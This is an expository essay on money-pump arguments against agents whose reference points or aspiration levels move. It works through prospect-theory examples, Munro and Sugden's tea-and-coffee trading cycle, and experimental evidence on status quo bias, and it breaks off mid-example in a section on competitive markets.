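# Money pumps against reference points and aspiration levels that move

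## Money pumps, reference points and aspiration levels

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that together are certain to leave the agent with less than it began with. Decision theorists use money pumps to test whether preferences are coherent. If an exploiter can take an agent's money merely by offering it trades it wants, something seems to be wrong with the agent's preferences. The exploiter chooses which trades to offer and sometimes also influences how the agent judges them.

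The classic money pump argument concerns agents whose preferences stay the same throughout the trades. But people often judge an outcome against a standard, such as what they already own, what they earned last year, what a colleague earns or what they expected to get. When the standard moves, their ranking of the options can change. Whether this exposes them to a money pump depends on what the standard is, how it moves, and how much of the movement they foresee.

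### The standard pump

The oldest example concerns a university post, and Gustafsson (2022) retells it with fees in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post because it carries more prestige for only a little less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 per swap. After three swaps, the candidate has his original offer again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

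Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the example in 1955 and credited Norman Dalkey with it; the name "money pump" came ten years later. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one meant to show that otherwise rational agents who break some rule of preference would, in at least one possible situation, pay for something they could have had for nothing, even though they knew beforehand what choices they would face. The argument does not require anyone to meet such a dean, and the size of the fee does not matter. But the candidate must prefer each new contract by enough that he would pay some small sum for it. He must also know the whole sequence of offers, since losing money to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality.

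The assumptions of fixed preferences and advance knowledge both cause trouble once the standard moves. An agent may have an orderly ranking at every moment and still trade in a circle, because its ranking changes between the first trade and the second. Gustafsson holds preferences constant and grants that there seems to be nothing irrational about revising them. So anyone arguing against a moving standard has to explain why this particular movement is a fault. They also have to specify whether the agent knew about the movement in advance, which is different from knowing the list of offers.

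### Certain loss, changed plans and average loss

Discussions of exploitability often run together three failures that need separate evidence.

The candidate suffers a sure loss, ending $60 down however events turn out. Gustafsson insists, with good reason, on measuring the loss against what the candidate held at the start rather than the best result he could have reached. Suppose you receive an endless series of offers, each adding a little to your money, but if you never stop accepting, you must return all of it and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. Anyone who prefers more money to less must therefore pass up a sure gain, so passing one up cannot be a sign of bad preferences.

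Dynamic inconsistency is making a plan and later preferring to depart from it although nothing unforeseen has happened. It need not cost anything. Suppose a traveller plans on Monday to take the train on Friday, but when Friday comes she prefers the bus, which costs the same, even though the fares and the weather haven't changed. Now suppose she began with a bus ticket, paid $2 on Monday to exchange it for a train ticket, and paid another $2 on Friday to change back. She is $4 down and holds the ticket she started with. Her change of mind led to a certain loss only because somebody charged for both exchanges and she came to want the ticket she had first given up.

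Losing money on average does not by itself show that a buyer's preferences conflict. A $6 ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50 is worth $5 on average, so a regular buyer can expect to lose $1 per ticket, although one ticket in ten puts its buyer $44 ahead. The buyer's preferences may be entirely stable. The average loss may come from risk attitudes or from probability weighting, which is treating small probabilities of extreme outcomes as larger than they are. A household that buys fire insurance also loses money on average, for reasons most people find sensible.

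### Reference points and the value function

A reference point is the level from which an agent counts outcomes as gains or losses. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people normally think of small outcomes in terms of gains, losses and neutral outcomes, such as keeping things as they are, rather than in terms of total wealth. That assumption is central to prospect theory, their 1979 account of risky choice.

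Write x for the outcome minus the reference point, so that x is positive for a gain and negative for a loss. Prospect theory attaches to x a value v(x), with v(0) = 0 and v rising throughout, and places two further conditions on v:

- Loss aversion: for every x above zero, −v(−x) is greater than v(x). A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.
- Diminishing sensitivity: v is concave for gains and convex for losses. Each further dollar counts for less the further it lies from the reference point.

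A simple function that meets both conditions is v(x) = √x for gains and v(x) = −2√(−x) for losses. A gain of $100 then has a value of 10 and a loss of $100 a value of −20. Increasing a loss from $100 to $200 lowers the value by about 8.3, while increasing a loss from $1,000 to $1,100 lowers it by about 3.1.

Moving the reference point can now reverse a choice. Suppose an agent who takes probabilities at face value must choose between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. With the reference point at $0, the sure sum has a value of about 7.1 and the gamble a value of 5, so the agent takes the sure sum. With the reference point at $100, the same sure sum is a loss of $50, with a value of about −14.1, and the same gamble is an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, with a value of −10, so the agent gambles. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) pointed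 to much experimental evidence that a change of reference point often reverses preferences, including where no risk is involved.

The curvature of the value function causes that reversal, and loss aversion plays no part in it. The factor of 2 multiplies both negative values, so the agent would still gamble if the factor were 1. Psychologists dispute how strong the case for loss aversion is. Yechiam (2018) reviewed the early studies that led Kahneman and Tversky to propose it and concluded that much of that evidence had been over-interpreted. A pump that needs loss aversion therefore rests on a more contested assumption than one that needs only curvature.

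### Aspiration levels and the threshold rule

An aspiration level is the level an outcome must reach for the agent to count it as good enough. The term comes from German psychology of the early 1930s. It entered economics when Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, used it to describe choosers with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate. His proposal was later called satisficing, which means searching for an option that meets an aspiration level without trying to find the best one.

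Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Prices above that are satisfactory and get a pay-off of 1, and prices below it get 0. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1, though any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have to choose between the two, because bids often arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before the next arrives. He added that a scale of 1 and 0 may be a fair approximation for someone to whom extra money soon matters very little.

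Simon's procedure doesn't use probabilities. The chooser looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and if none turns up, searches further or settles for less. A closely related rule that does use probabilities, the threshold rule, is to choose the option most likely to reach the aspiration level. Let a be that level, and let u(x) be 1 when x is at or above a and 0 when x is below it. The expected value of u is then the probability of reaching a, so following the threshold rule is the same as maximising the expected value of this step function. If some option is certain to be satisfactory, both Simon's procedure and the threshold rule will accept it. They differ when every option might fall short of a, because Simon's chooser then has nothing to pick, while the threshold rule still selects the option most likely to succeed.

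For the same sure $50 and the same even chance of $100 or nothing, everything depends on where the level lies:

| Aspiration level | Chance that the sure $50 reaches it | Chance that the gamble reaches it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| above $0, up to $50 | 1 | 0.5 | sure $50 |
| above $50, up to $100 | 0 | 0.5 | gamble |
| above $100 | 0 | 0 | tie |

An exploiter who could raise the level from $40 to $80 would turn a cautious agent into a gambler.

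When the options are all sure sums of money, though, moving the aspiration level cannot make the agent strictly prefer a smaller sum to a larger one. If $45 reaches the level, so does $50. A chain of strictly preferred swaps can therefore only increase the agent's money. The same holds for the prospect-theory value function v, because v is increasing and so ranks $50 above $45 from any reference point. A pump needs something besides sure sums and a moving level or reference point.

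Ties can make an agent lose money. An agent with an aspiration level of $40 is indifferent between $50 and $45, so if it accepts any trade that it does not regard as worse, it can give up $5 by trading one for the other. Taking the larger sum whenever the probabilities of reaching the level tie would prevent this loss. A second good can also lead to losses. The candidate moves from $6,000 to $5,500 and then to $5,000 because he weighs prestige against salary. If salary were the only good, he would not pay for either swap.

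Adding risk is enough to make an agent with a moving aspiration level exploitable. Suppose that an agent has $50 and an aspiration level of $80. An exploiter offers to swap the $50 for a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $100. The agent accepts because the ticket might reach the level and the $50 cannot. Before the draw, the level falls to $5, and the exploiter offers to buy the ticket back for $5. The agent accepts again because the $5 is certain to reach the new level, while the ticket has only a one-in-ten chance. It has gone from $50 to $5 before any draw takes place. The agent would never have swapped $50 for $5 directly, but each trade was between a sure sum and the ticket, so it never had to choose a smaller sure sum over a larger one.

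The fall in the level is stipulated here, and a serious argument needs an account of what would cause it. Simon expected the level to rise when a chooser finds satisfactory options easily and to fall when they are hard to find. He saw this as useful because a falling level eventually makes some available option acceptable, so the search can end.

A pump of this kind is limited evidence against satisficing in general. In *Satisficing*, a survey of the field, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) distinguish risk, where the chooser knows the options, the outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where nobody can list them all. They find that satisficing is typically inferior to optimising under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty. Money-pump arguments specify every offer in advance, so they test satisficing under risk, where it does worse. A house seller who cannot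 know what bids will come may do well to let the acceptable price move, even if the same habit would ruin someone offered a contrived sequence of lottery tickets.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

How much the agent loses also depends on how it deals with its future preferences. A naive agent does not foresee them, a sophisticated agent plans around them, and a resolute agent carries out its original plan regardless.

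The three agents fare very differently with the lottery ticket. The naive agent buys it intending to wait for the draw, then sells it for $5, for a certain loss of $45. The sophisticated agent knows that its aspiration level will fall and that it will then sell, so it treats the first offer as a choice between keeping $50 and ending up with $5. Both amounts fall short of its present level of $80, so the threshold rule ranks them equally, and an agent that breaks ties in favour of more money keeps its $50. The resolute agent buys the ticket and refuses to sell. It makes a poor bargain, since it gives up $50 for a ticket worth $10 on average, but it has a one-in-ten chance of ending up with $100 and is not money-pumped.

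In the university case, foresight protects the candidate only against the dean's simplest scheme. A sophisticated candidate works backwards. He sees that if he takes the associate post, he will then pay for the full professorship, so he pays one fee for the assistant post and stops there, with a contract he prefers to his original one. Gustafsson describes a revised scheme that exploits him anyway. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep his full professorship for a fee. If he refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. At the last step, the candidate would take the assistant post over the full professorship. Foreseeing this, he would take the associate post at the step before. He therefore starts with a choice between the full professorship minus a fee and the associate post, and he pays the fee to keep the post he already had.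 This reasoning relies on the same cyclic preferences at every step, so it does not automatically apply to an agent with a moving standard. An exploiter would have to design a new scheme based on how that agent's standard moves.

A resolute candidate could defeat the revised scheme by planning to refuse everything and then refusing. Gustafsson thinks this defence fails. If the candidate at the last step prefers the assistant post, all things considered, then sticking to the plan means choosing against his own preference. If adopting the plan changes his preferences, then he has escaped only by giving up the preferences under attack, and so has conceded the critic's point. Defenders of resolute choice reject the assumption behind the first half of this reply, that only the options still open should guide a choice. The second half applies oddly to an agent with a moving threshold, because its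 preferences change anyway, and sticking to an earlier plan may mean keeping the old preferences and refusing the new ones.

### What moves a threshold

Four things can shift a reference point or an aspiration level, and an exploiter can use each in a different way. The agent's current holdings are the most direct, since every trade changes them and may change the standard for judging the next trade. Past results act more slowly. An investor who made 12 per cent last year may regard 8 per cent as a failure this year, and a generous early deal could raise an agent's standard in the same way. Rivals' results can raise the standard while the agent's own position stays the same, so an exploiter might need only to show a saleswoman her colleague's figures. Expectations can shift the standard before anything has happened, as when a worker who has counted on a $1,000 bonus receives $800 and treats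 it as a loss of $200.

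## How a reference point that follows one's holdings can produce a trading cycle

An agent whose reference point follows its holdings may trade in a circle when there is a second good besides money, even if nobody offers it a lottery. Munro and Sugden (2001) constructed such a circle from three swaps in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, using Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 theory of riskless choice. With money alone, such a reference point cannot make the agent swap a larger sure sum for a smaller one.

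### Tversky and Kahneman's model of riskless choice

The model extends prospect theory from gambles for money to bundles of goods, such as one packet of tea and three of coffee. Each reference point is itself a bundle, and the agent has a separate ranking of bundles for each one. On its own, each ranking is conventional in that it covers every pair of bundles, contains no cycles and places more of a good above less of it. The new assumptions concern how the ranking changes when the reference point moves.

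These assumptions are easiest to see in the model's additive form, in which each good contributes a value for its change from the reference point. For two goods, with x = (x₁, x₂) as the bundle on offer and r = (r₁, r₂) as the reference point:

u(x, r) = v₁(x₁ − r₁) + v₂(x₂ − r₂)

Both v₁ and v₂ have the shape that prospect theory gives to the value of money. When the reference point r is the agent's current holding, keeping it has a value of zero, so the agent accepts a swap to x whenever u(x, r) is positive.

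Tversky and Kahneman did not present this form explicitly, but Kahneman confirmed to Munro and Sugden that the two had started from it. Their finished model is more general, perhaps because the additive form has odd implications. It cannot represent goods that are worth more together, such as a printer and its ink. It also cannot describe someone who is reluctant to swap chocolate for cola but doesn't mind which brand of either he has. Because only changes count, an agent who trades some coffee for tea at the market price will want to make the same trade again once the reference point has moved to the new holdings, and will continue until the coffee runs out.

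Despite these faults, the additive form is enough to show that the 1991 model permits cycles, because it is a special case of that model. Tversky and Kahneman took the reference point as given and did not specify what determines it, so getting a cycle also requires assuming that the reference point follows the agent's current holdings.

### Munro and Sugden's cycle

The goods in the example have no names, so call the first tea and the second coffee. The bundle (1, 3) is then one packet of tea and three of coffee. Munro and Sugden assign these values to changes in holdings:

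| Good | Lose 2 | Lose 1 | Gain 1 | Gain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | −14 | −13 | 12 | 13 |
| Coffee | −18 | −10 | 9 | 17 |

The figures satisfy the model's assumptions, since each loss outweighs the gain of the same size, and a second packet gained or lost counts for less than the first.

The agent starts with (1, 3). An exploiter offers (2, 2), which means gaining a packet of tea and losing a packet of coffee. The value is 12 − 10 = 2, so the agent accepts, and (2, 2) becomes the new reference point. The exploiter then offers (3, 1). This is the same exchange of one coffee for one tea, again worth 2, and the agent accepts. Finally, the exploiter offers (1, 3). Relative to (3, 1), the agent would lose two packets of tea and gain two of coffee, for a value of −14 + 17 = 3. The agent accepts and is back to its original bundle.

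At no point in the circle is the agent's ranking of the three bundles incoherent. Working out the value of every bundle from every reference point gives:

| Reference point | Value of (1, 3) | Value of (2, 2) | Value of (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| (2, 2) | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −4 | 0 |

Each row puts the bundles in a clear order. The trouble is that whichever bundle the agent holds, it ranks another one highest.

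So far the agent has lost nothing. Now suppose the exploiter charges $1 per swap, and the agent treats money as a third good, where each dollar lost has a value of −1 and the reference point follows its balance. The three swaps are then worth 1, 1 and 2 to the agent, so it still accepts them all. After one round it has its tea and coffee back but is $3 poorer. The exploiter needs only two packets of tea to start, and ends with the same two packets plus the $3. It could take almost $7 per round by charging just under $2, $2 and $3 for the respective swaps. Because the agent compares each new offer with its reduced balance, its preferences don't prevent further rounds until its money runs out.

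### Why the gains add up

Adding up the values separately for each good shows that the profit comes entirely from tea. The agent experiences two gains of one packet of tea and one loss of two packets, for a total of 12 + 12 − 14 = 10. With coffee, it experiences two losses of one packet and one gain of two, for a total of −10 − 10 + 17 = −3. Together these make 7, the same as the sum of the three swaps. The two one-packet gains of tea outweigh the two-packet loss because losing two packets at once feels less than twice as bad as losing one.

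The exploiter therefore has to hand over the tea one packet at a time and take it back all at once. From (1, 3), the agent would refuse to go straight to (3, 1), because that trade has a value of −5. From (3, 1), it would refuse to return through (2, 2), because giving up one packet of tea for one of coffee has a value of −13 + 9 = −4.

Loss aversion makes the agent harder to exploit, and it rules out any cycle of only two swaps. If the agent makes a swap and then reverses it, it gains and loses the same amount of each good, and each loss outweighs the matching gain. The values of the two swaps therefore add up to less than zero, as 2 and −4 do here, so the agent will refuse at least one. In a longer chain, the agent can gain a good in small steps and lose it in one large step, and diminishing sensitivity to losses can then outweigh loss aversion.

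In this example, sensitivity to losses has to diminish steeply. With the other figures unchanged, the agent accepts the final swap only if losing two packets of tea has a value above −17. Losing one has a value of −13, so the second packet must add less than 4 to the loss, under a third of what the first adds. Under a square-root value function, a second unit lost adds about 41 per cent of what the first adds, which is too much. This example shows only that the model permits a cycle, not that ordinary preferences contain one.

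### When no cycle can occur

In the additive form, cycles of every length are ruled out if each good's value function lies on or below some straight line through zero. That is, for each good there is a number k such that v(w) ≤ kw for every change w, whether gain or loss. Different goods may have different values of k.

To see why this excludes a cycle, take any series of swaps that brings the agent back to its original bundle. Let the changes in one good over the series be w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. The agent ends with as much of the good as it started with, so these changes sum to zero. Therefore:

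v(w₁) + v(w₂) + … + v(wₙ) ≤ k(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = 0

The same holds for every other good, so the total value of all the swaps in the loop, added across goods, is zero or less. If every swap were an improvement, each would have a positive value and the total would be positive. At least one swap in the loop is therefore not an improvement.

An agent that accepts swaps it is indifferent about might still complete the loop if the swaps are free, but it will not pay to do so. Fees totalling F dollars make the changes in money sum to −F. If money meets the condition too, the values around the loop sum to −kF or less, where k is the slope of the line for money and is positive because gaining a dollar has a positive value. At least one swap must therefore make the agent strictly worse off by its own valuation, and the agent refuses that swap.

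Loss aversion with constant slopes meets the condition. Suppose each unit gained adds a to value and each unit lost subtracts b, with b at least as large as a. Any line with a slope between a and b will do, because it is at least as steep as the value function for gains and no steeper for losses, and so lies on or above it throughout. For example, suppose gaining a packet of tea adds 12 and losing one subtracts 13, however many packets change hands, and the figures for coffee are 9 and 10. The first two swaps are still worth 2 each. The swap back to (1, 3) is now worth −26 + 18 = −8, so the agent stays at (3, 1).

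The original figures meet the condition for coffee but not for tea. A gain of one packet of tea is worth 12, so the line would need a slope of at least 12. But a loss of two packets is worth −14, so the slope could be at most 7. For coffee, a line with a slope of 9 passes through or above all four listed values.

Munro and Sugden state in a note, without giving the proof, that the agent never trades in a circle if every value function is strictly concave over losses as well as gains. This follows from the argument above, because a concave function that passes through zero always lies on or below some straight line through zero. Such an agent is still loss-averse and values each further gain less than the last. It differs from Tversky and Kahneman's agent only in that each further unit lost hurts more than the one before.

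Breaking the condition allows a cycle but does not guarantee one. Suppose an agent values a gain of w units of any good at √w and a loss of w units at −2√w. This curve is so steep just above zero that it rises above every straight line through zero. Yet with only two such goods there is no cycle. The agent accepts g units of one good for l units of the other only if √g is greater than 2√l, that is, only if g is more than 4l. Over a closed loop, the agent gains as many units in total as it loses, so the gain cannot be more than four times the loss in every swap.

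Six such goods are enough for a cycle. The agent starts with five units of each, and every swap takes five units of one good and gives one unit of each of the other five. The five small gains are worth 1 each and the loss counts for 2√5, or about 4.47, so each swap is worth about 0.53 to the agent. After six swaps, each taking a different good, the agent has lost and gained five units of every good and is back where it started. An exploiter who can spread gains over many goods and concentrate the loss in one does not need the very steep drop in sensitivity that the tea example relies on.

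### What the cycle assumes about the agent

The cycle requires the reference point to reach the new bundle before the next offer arrives. Suppose it stays at (1, 3) after the agent has moved to (2, 2). Relative to (1, 3), the next bundle, (3, 1), has a value of −5 and (2, 2) has a value of 2, so the agent refuses the trade. Slow adjustment gives only limited protection, though, because an exploiter with enough time can wait for the reference point to catch up.

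In some settings the reference point may adjust to new holdings quickly. Munro and Sugden cite an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which owning a mug or a chocolate bar for a few minutes was enough to make people favour it. But they also note that a reference point may be what someone is used to consuming, which can differ from what he owns. A man who buys a newspaper every morning does not own one as he approaches the news-stand, but he may still regard going without it as a loss. This kind of reference point, which economists model in the same way as habit formation, changes over many purchases, so a quick series of swaps might hardly move it.

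The cycle also requires that the agent does not foresee how its reference point will move. Munro and Sugden explicitly assume this of the traders in their theory, and cite some experimental evidence that people fail to predict how owning something will change their preferences. For a naive agent that holds (1, 3) and knows all three offers and the $1 fees, the best plan is to take (2, 2) and stop. Once it has (2, 2), it wants (3, 1) and abandons the plan. This is dynamic inconsistency, and with the fees it leads to a certain loss.

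A sophisticated agent escapes the cycle if the exploiter makes only one round of offers. It knows that at (3, 1) it would pay to return to (1, 3), so accepting (3, 1) when it holds (2, 2) would leave it with (1, 3) and two more fees to pay. From (2, 2), the bundle (1, 3) has a value of −4 even before the fees, so the agent keeps (2, 2). It has paid $1 for (2, 2), which it preferred to (1, 3) when it bought it and still prefers now.

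The dean's revised scheme from the university example does not work on this agent. If the agent refuses every offer, it keeps (1, 3) as both its holding and its reference point. With that reference point, it ranks (2, 2) first, (1, 3) second and (3, 1) last, so it has no reason to pay to avoid a later offer. To profit, an exploiter would have to get the agent to make a swap.

### Whether anyone trades this way

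Munro and Sugden knew of no observed cycle that diminishing sensitivity might have caused, and they did not think such cycles could be a normal feature of behaviour. If they were, goods would pass from hand to hand endlessly, slowed only by the costs of trading. In 1969, Amos Tversky had found that some people's preferences among lotteries form a cycle. He proposed that people ignore small differences in probability, so a chain of small changes they overlook adds up to a large one they notice. The tea drinker instead gives small changes disproportionate weight.

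Munro and Sugden also questioned the assumption that makes the cycle possible, diminishing sensitivity to losses. Experiments on choices between gambles support it, but none of the reference-point effects they reviewed in riskless choice depended on it. In the additive form, it also has the strange implication that a household that could no longer quite afford its usual basket would keep every good but one at the usual level and make the whole cut in that one. They knew of no evidence for this either. They admitted that dropping the assumption only for losses would be ad hoc, because the same psychological idea motivates it for gains, so they built a different theory that excludes cycles by an axiom. *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (2021), a later model of how often people choose each option, also assumes a no-cycle condition.

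No one seems to have tested this cycle directly. *In the Long Run We All Trade* reports the closest experiment, which examined whether people become less reluctant to part with goods they own when they can trade repeatedly. Participants were much more willing to trade in the second period than in the first. This makes a series of swaps more plausible than single-trade experiments suggest, but the experiment tested a prediction about how much people trade, and people can trade more without returning to where they started. Participants also seemed to become more sophisticated as the experiment went on, which would make them harder to exploit. A direct test would offer each person a good in small steps, then offer to take it all back in a single swap, charging a fee for every trade.

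## What blocks the cycle: attachment to holdings, learning and competition

Every swap in a trading cycle requires the agent to give up something it holds, which people are often reluctant to do. Economists call this reluctance status quo bias, or the endowment effect when it concerns goods that people own. Munro and Sugden suggest that whatever psychological mechanism produces the bias also tends to impede cycles, because each step departs from the status quo. But the bias may be too weak to stop a particular swap, and people may lose it with experience.

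### How attachment separates buying and selling prices

Suppose that gaining a mug is worth 6 to an agent and gaining a dollar is worth 1, and that losing either counts twice as much as gaining it. The agent will pay at most $3 for a mug, since each dollar paid counts as 2. Once it owns the mug and its reference point has adjusted to include it, it will sell for no less than $12, since losing the mug counts as 12 and each dollar received counts as 1. At prices between $3 and $12, it won't buy a mug if it has none, or sell one it already owns.

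Loss aversion therefore rules out a two-swap pump here too, since an exploiter who sold the agent the mug and bought it back would lose at least $9. Such a pump works only on someone who would pay more for a mug than they would accept to give it up. Munro and Sugden point out that this is the opposite of the usual finding. In surveys, the average selling price is often several times the average buying price, and laboratory experiments also find a gap.

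The same assumptions predict what the mug is worth to the agent in two other situations:

| Situation | What the agent weighs | Price at which it is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a mug | A gain of 6 against 2 per dollar paid | $3 |
| Choosing between a free mug and free cash | A gain of 6 against 1 per dollar received | $6 |
| Paying to avoid losing a mug | A loss of 12 against 2 per dollar paid | $6 |
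| Selling a mug | A loss of 12 against 1 per dollar received | $12 |

Experiments support this ordering. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found in 1990 that people choosing between a good and money value the good at more than buyers would pay and less than sellers would accept. Bateman and colleagues replicated this in 1997 and found the same for payments to avoid a loss.

In longer cycles, reluctance to part with holdings may reduce an exploiter's profit without stopping the cycle. The tea and coffee trader of the previous section was loss-averse, yet it valued its three swaps at $2, $2 and $3. Suppose it also feels a fixed reluctance, worth $1, to part with whatever it holds. The swaps are then worth $1, $1 and $2, and the most an exploiter can charge falls from almost $7 per round to almost $4. The cycle stops only when the reluctance reaches $2, because the trader then gains nothing from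 the first two swaps.

### Experiments on ownership

The best-known experiment on swapping goods is Knetsch's (1989) test with mugs and chocolate bars. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) describes its design. Knetsch randomly divided participants into three groups and gave each person in the first a chocolate bar, each person in the second a mug and those in the third nothing. The owners could exchange their gift for the other item at no cost, just by asking. The people with no gift could choose either item, and they split roughly evenly. About 90 per cent of the owners in each group kept what they had, although random assignment should have left about half of them with the item they would not have chosen.

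Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, treat this result as direct support for status quo bias, but they also cite critical work by Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, who argue that experimental procedures can produce both the reluctance to swap and the gap in prices. For example, participants may misunderstand how the experimenter will use the price they state, or take a gift as a hint that it is the better item. If such procedures explain much of the result, people outside the laboratory have less protection against a pump than the 90 per cent figure suggests.

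However, a tendency to keep what one has does not require a gap between buying and selling prices. Masatlioglu and Ok show that a model can build in status quo bias and still allow an agent's two prices to be equal. Evidence against the price gap therefore does not necessarily show that people will swap freely.

### Conditions that exclude cycles

To exclude cycles entirely, theorists have to restrict how preferences change with holdings. Munro and Sugden do so with an axiom they call weak acyclicity. Suppose an agent can get from x to y by a series of swaps, each of which it is willing to make given what it holds at the time. Under the axiom, the agent does not strictly prefer x once it holds y. Under a stricter version, it is not even willing to return to x. The stricter version requires status quo bias, which the weak one only permits.

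Assuming that there are no cycles does not explain why there are none, but Munro and Sugden also give a family of preferences that satisfies the axiom. In one simple case, an agent holding r₁ packets of tea and r₂ of coffee strictly prefers another bundle (x₁, x₂) only if

r₁√r₁/x₁ + r₂√r₂/x₂ < √r₁ + √r₂

Any bundle that passes this test also has a higher value of √x₁ + √x₂ than the current holding. Munro and Sugden call the preferences this sum represents long-run preferences, because they do not depend on the reference point. Every swap the agent strictly prefers moves it up the long-run ranking, so a series of such swaps cannot return it to its original holding.

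For an agent that holds (1, 4), the right-hand side is 3. The bundle (2, 3.5) gives about 2.8 on the left-hand side, so the agent accepts it, and its long-run value rises from 3 to about 3.3. The bundle (2.5, 2.5) gives 3.6, so the agent refuses it, even though the trade would raise its long-run value to about 3.2. If the agent already held (2.5, 2.5), it would refuse to swap it for (1, 4). The attachment that keeps the agent out of cycles therefore also makes it refuse a trade that it would not want to reverse.

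*Anchored preference relations* (Sagi, 2006) gives another condition, which Apesteguia and Ballester call "no-regret". If an agent holding y would swap it for x, it must prefer x to y from every reference point. This excludes cycles because, from any fixed reference point, each bundle in a series of strictly preferred swaps ranks above the one before it. A ranking from a fixed reference point contains no cycles, so the series cannot return to its start.

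A weaker requirement, that the agent prefers x to y once it holds x, would not block the cycle. The tea and coffee trader meets it, since after every swap it prefers its new bundle to the one it just gave up. The cycle arises because, when the trader later holds (3, 1), it ranks (1, 3) above (2, 2), which reverses the preference behind its first swap.

In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, a utility function U describes the agent's choices when it has no status quo. When it has one, the agent considers only the options that are appealing from that status quo and picks the one with the highest U. Holding something can therefore make the agent refuse an option with a higher U, but it never makes the agent strictly prefer one with a lower U. If the options include amounts of money and U rises with money, no series of strictly preferred swaps can return the agent to its original goods with less cash.

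The model achieves this partly by excluding cases where the status quo changes how someone ranks the other options, a possibility Masatlioglu and Ok acknowledge. A woman with a job in New York, for example, might compare offers from Boston and San Diego differently because she already works in a big East Coast city, even if she is sure to leave. The tea and coffee trader's holdings affect its rankings in this way, so the model cannot describe that trader.

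The economist Michael Mandler has used status quo maintenance to defend agents with incomplete preferences, who cannot rank some pairs of options even as equally good. Suppose a man can't rank a job in Boston against one in San Diego, and still can't when the Boston salary rises by $1,000. If he accepts any swap that he does not regard as worse, he can move from the better-paid Boston job to San Diego, then to the worse-paid Boston job, and lose $1,000. Under status quo maintenance, he moves only when he definitely prefers the new job, so he stays in the better-paid Boston job.

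His choices will still look cyclic to an observer. He keeps the worse-paid Boston job when offered San Diego, keeps San Diego when offered the better-paid Boston job, and takes the better-paid Boston job over the worse-paid one. But in two of these choices he keeps the job he has, so nobody can lead him around the cycle. This defence works only if the preferences he does have stay fixed. If they changed with his holdings, he could have a definite preference for each new job in turn and still go around.

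### Whether the protection fades

People who trade often seem to become less attached to what they hold. In 2003, John List reported that in a sports card market, the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. Several laboratory studies have found that the gap shrinks as people repeat an auction.

Part of that shrinkage may come from the auctions themselves. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With ten bidders, that price is above most bids, so if people adjust their bids towards the prices they see, typical bids will rise. In the corresponding auction for sellers, typical asking prices will fall. The gap then narrows even if nobody has become less attached to anything. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler found this pattern for coffee mugs in 2001. When they used the ninth price instead of the second, buyers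 offered less over time and sellers asked for more.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, ran repeated markets designed to control for this effect. The gap between buying and selling prices still decayed, but preference reversal did not. In a typical preference reversal, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher cash value on the riskier bet.

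A gap between buying and selling prices can protect someone who exhibits preference reversal. Suppose a woman values the riskier bet at $8 and the safer one at $5, but would choose the safer bet over the riskier one. If she will buy or sell at these values, an exploiter can sell her the riskier bet for $8, exchange it for the safer one and buy that back for $5. She is $3 poorer and holds no bet. But if she would pay no more than $4 for the riskier bet, the same three trades leave her $1 better off. If experience closes the gap but leaves the reversal intact, she loses that protection.

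The result also counts against the common view that people in markets gradually correct costly errors, such as paying more for a good than it is worth to them or missing a bargain by bidding too low. Such corrections should reduce preference reversals as well as the price gap. Loomes and colleagues conclude that market experience cannot be relied on to remove inconsistencies in general.

People appear to learn more effectively from being pumped. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put participants with inconsistent choices and valuations through cycles of trades that lost them money. According to Loomes and colleagues, those who faced the same tasks repeatedly soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided being exploited in new preference-reversal tasks.

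In 2003, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson extended to hypothetical lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. It worked mainly by lowering the value people put on the riskier bet. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, without taking anyone's money.

Chu and Chu compelled inconsistent participants to trade, which bypassed the reluctance that might have stopped a cycle. Their experiment shows that people learn from being pumped, but not that they would have accepted each trade if free to refuse. Loomes and colleagues doubt that people learn the same lesson in everyday life, where such obvious money pumps are rare outside confidence tricks. A simple habit, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, probably protects people there, and someone can have that habit without having consistent preferences.

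### Competition between exploiters

Competition among traders may protect even someone who never learns. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment. Consumers in their model can have mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour, and a monopolist could exploit some of these consumers.

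Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with three days of consumption, c₁, c₂ and c₃. On any day, the consumer gives everything after that day half weight:

- On day 1, she maximises ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃).
- On day 2, she maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On day 1 she treats days 2 and 3 alike, but on day 2 she favours day 2 over day 3. She is naive, meaning that she does not foresee this change. She starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3.

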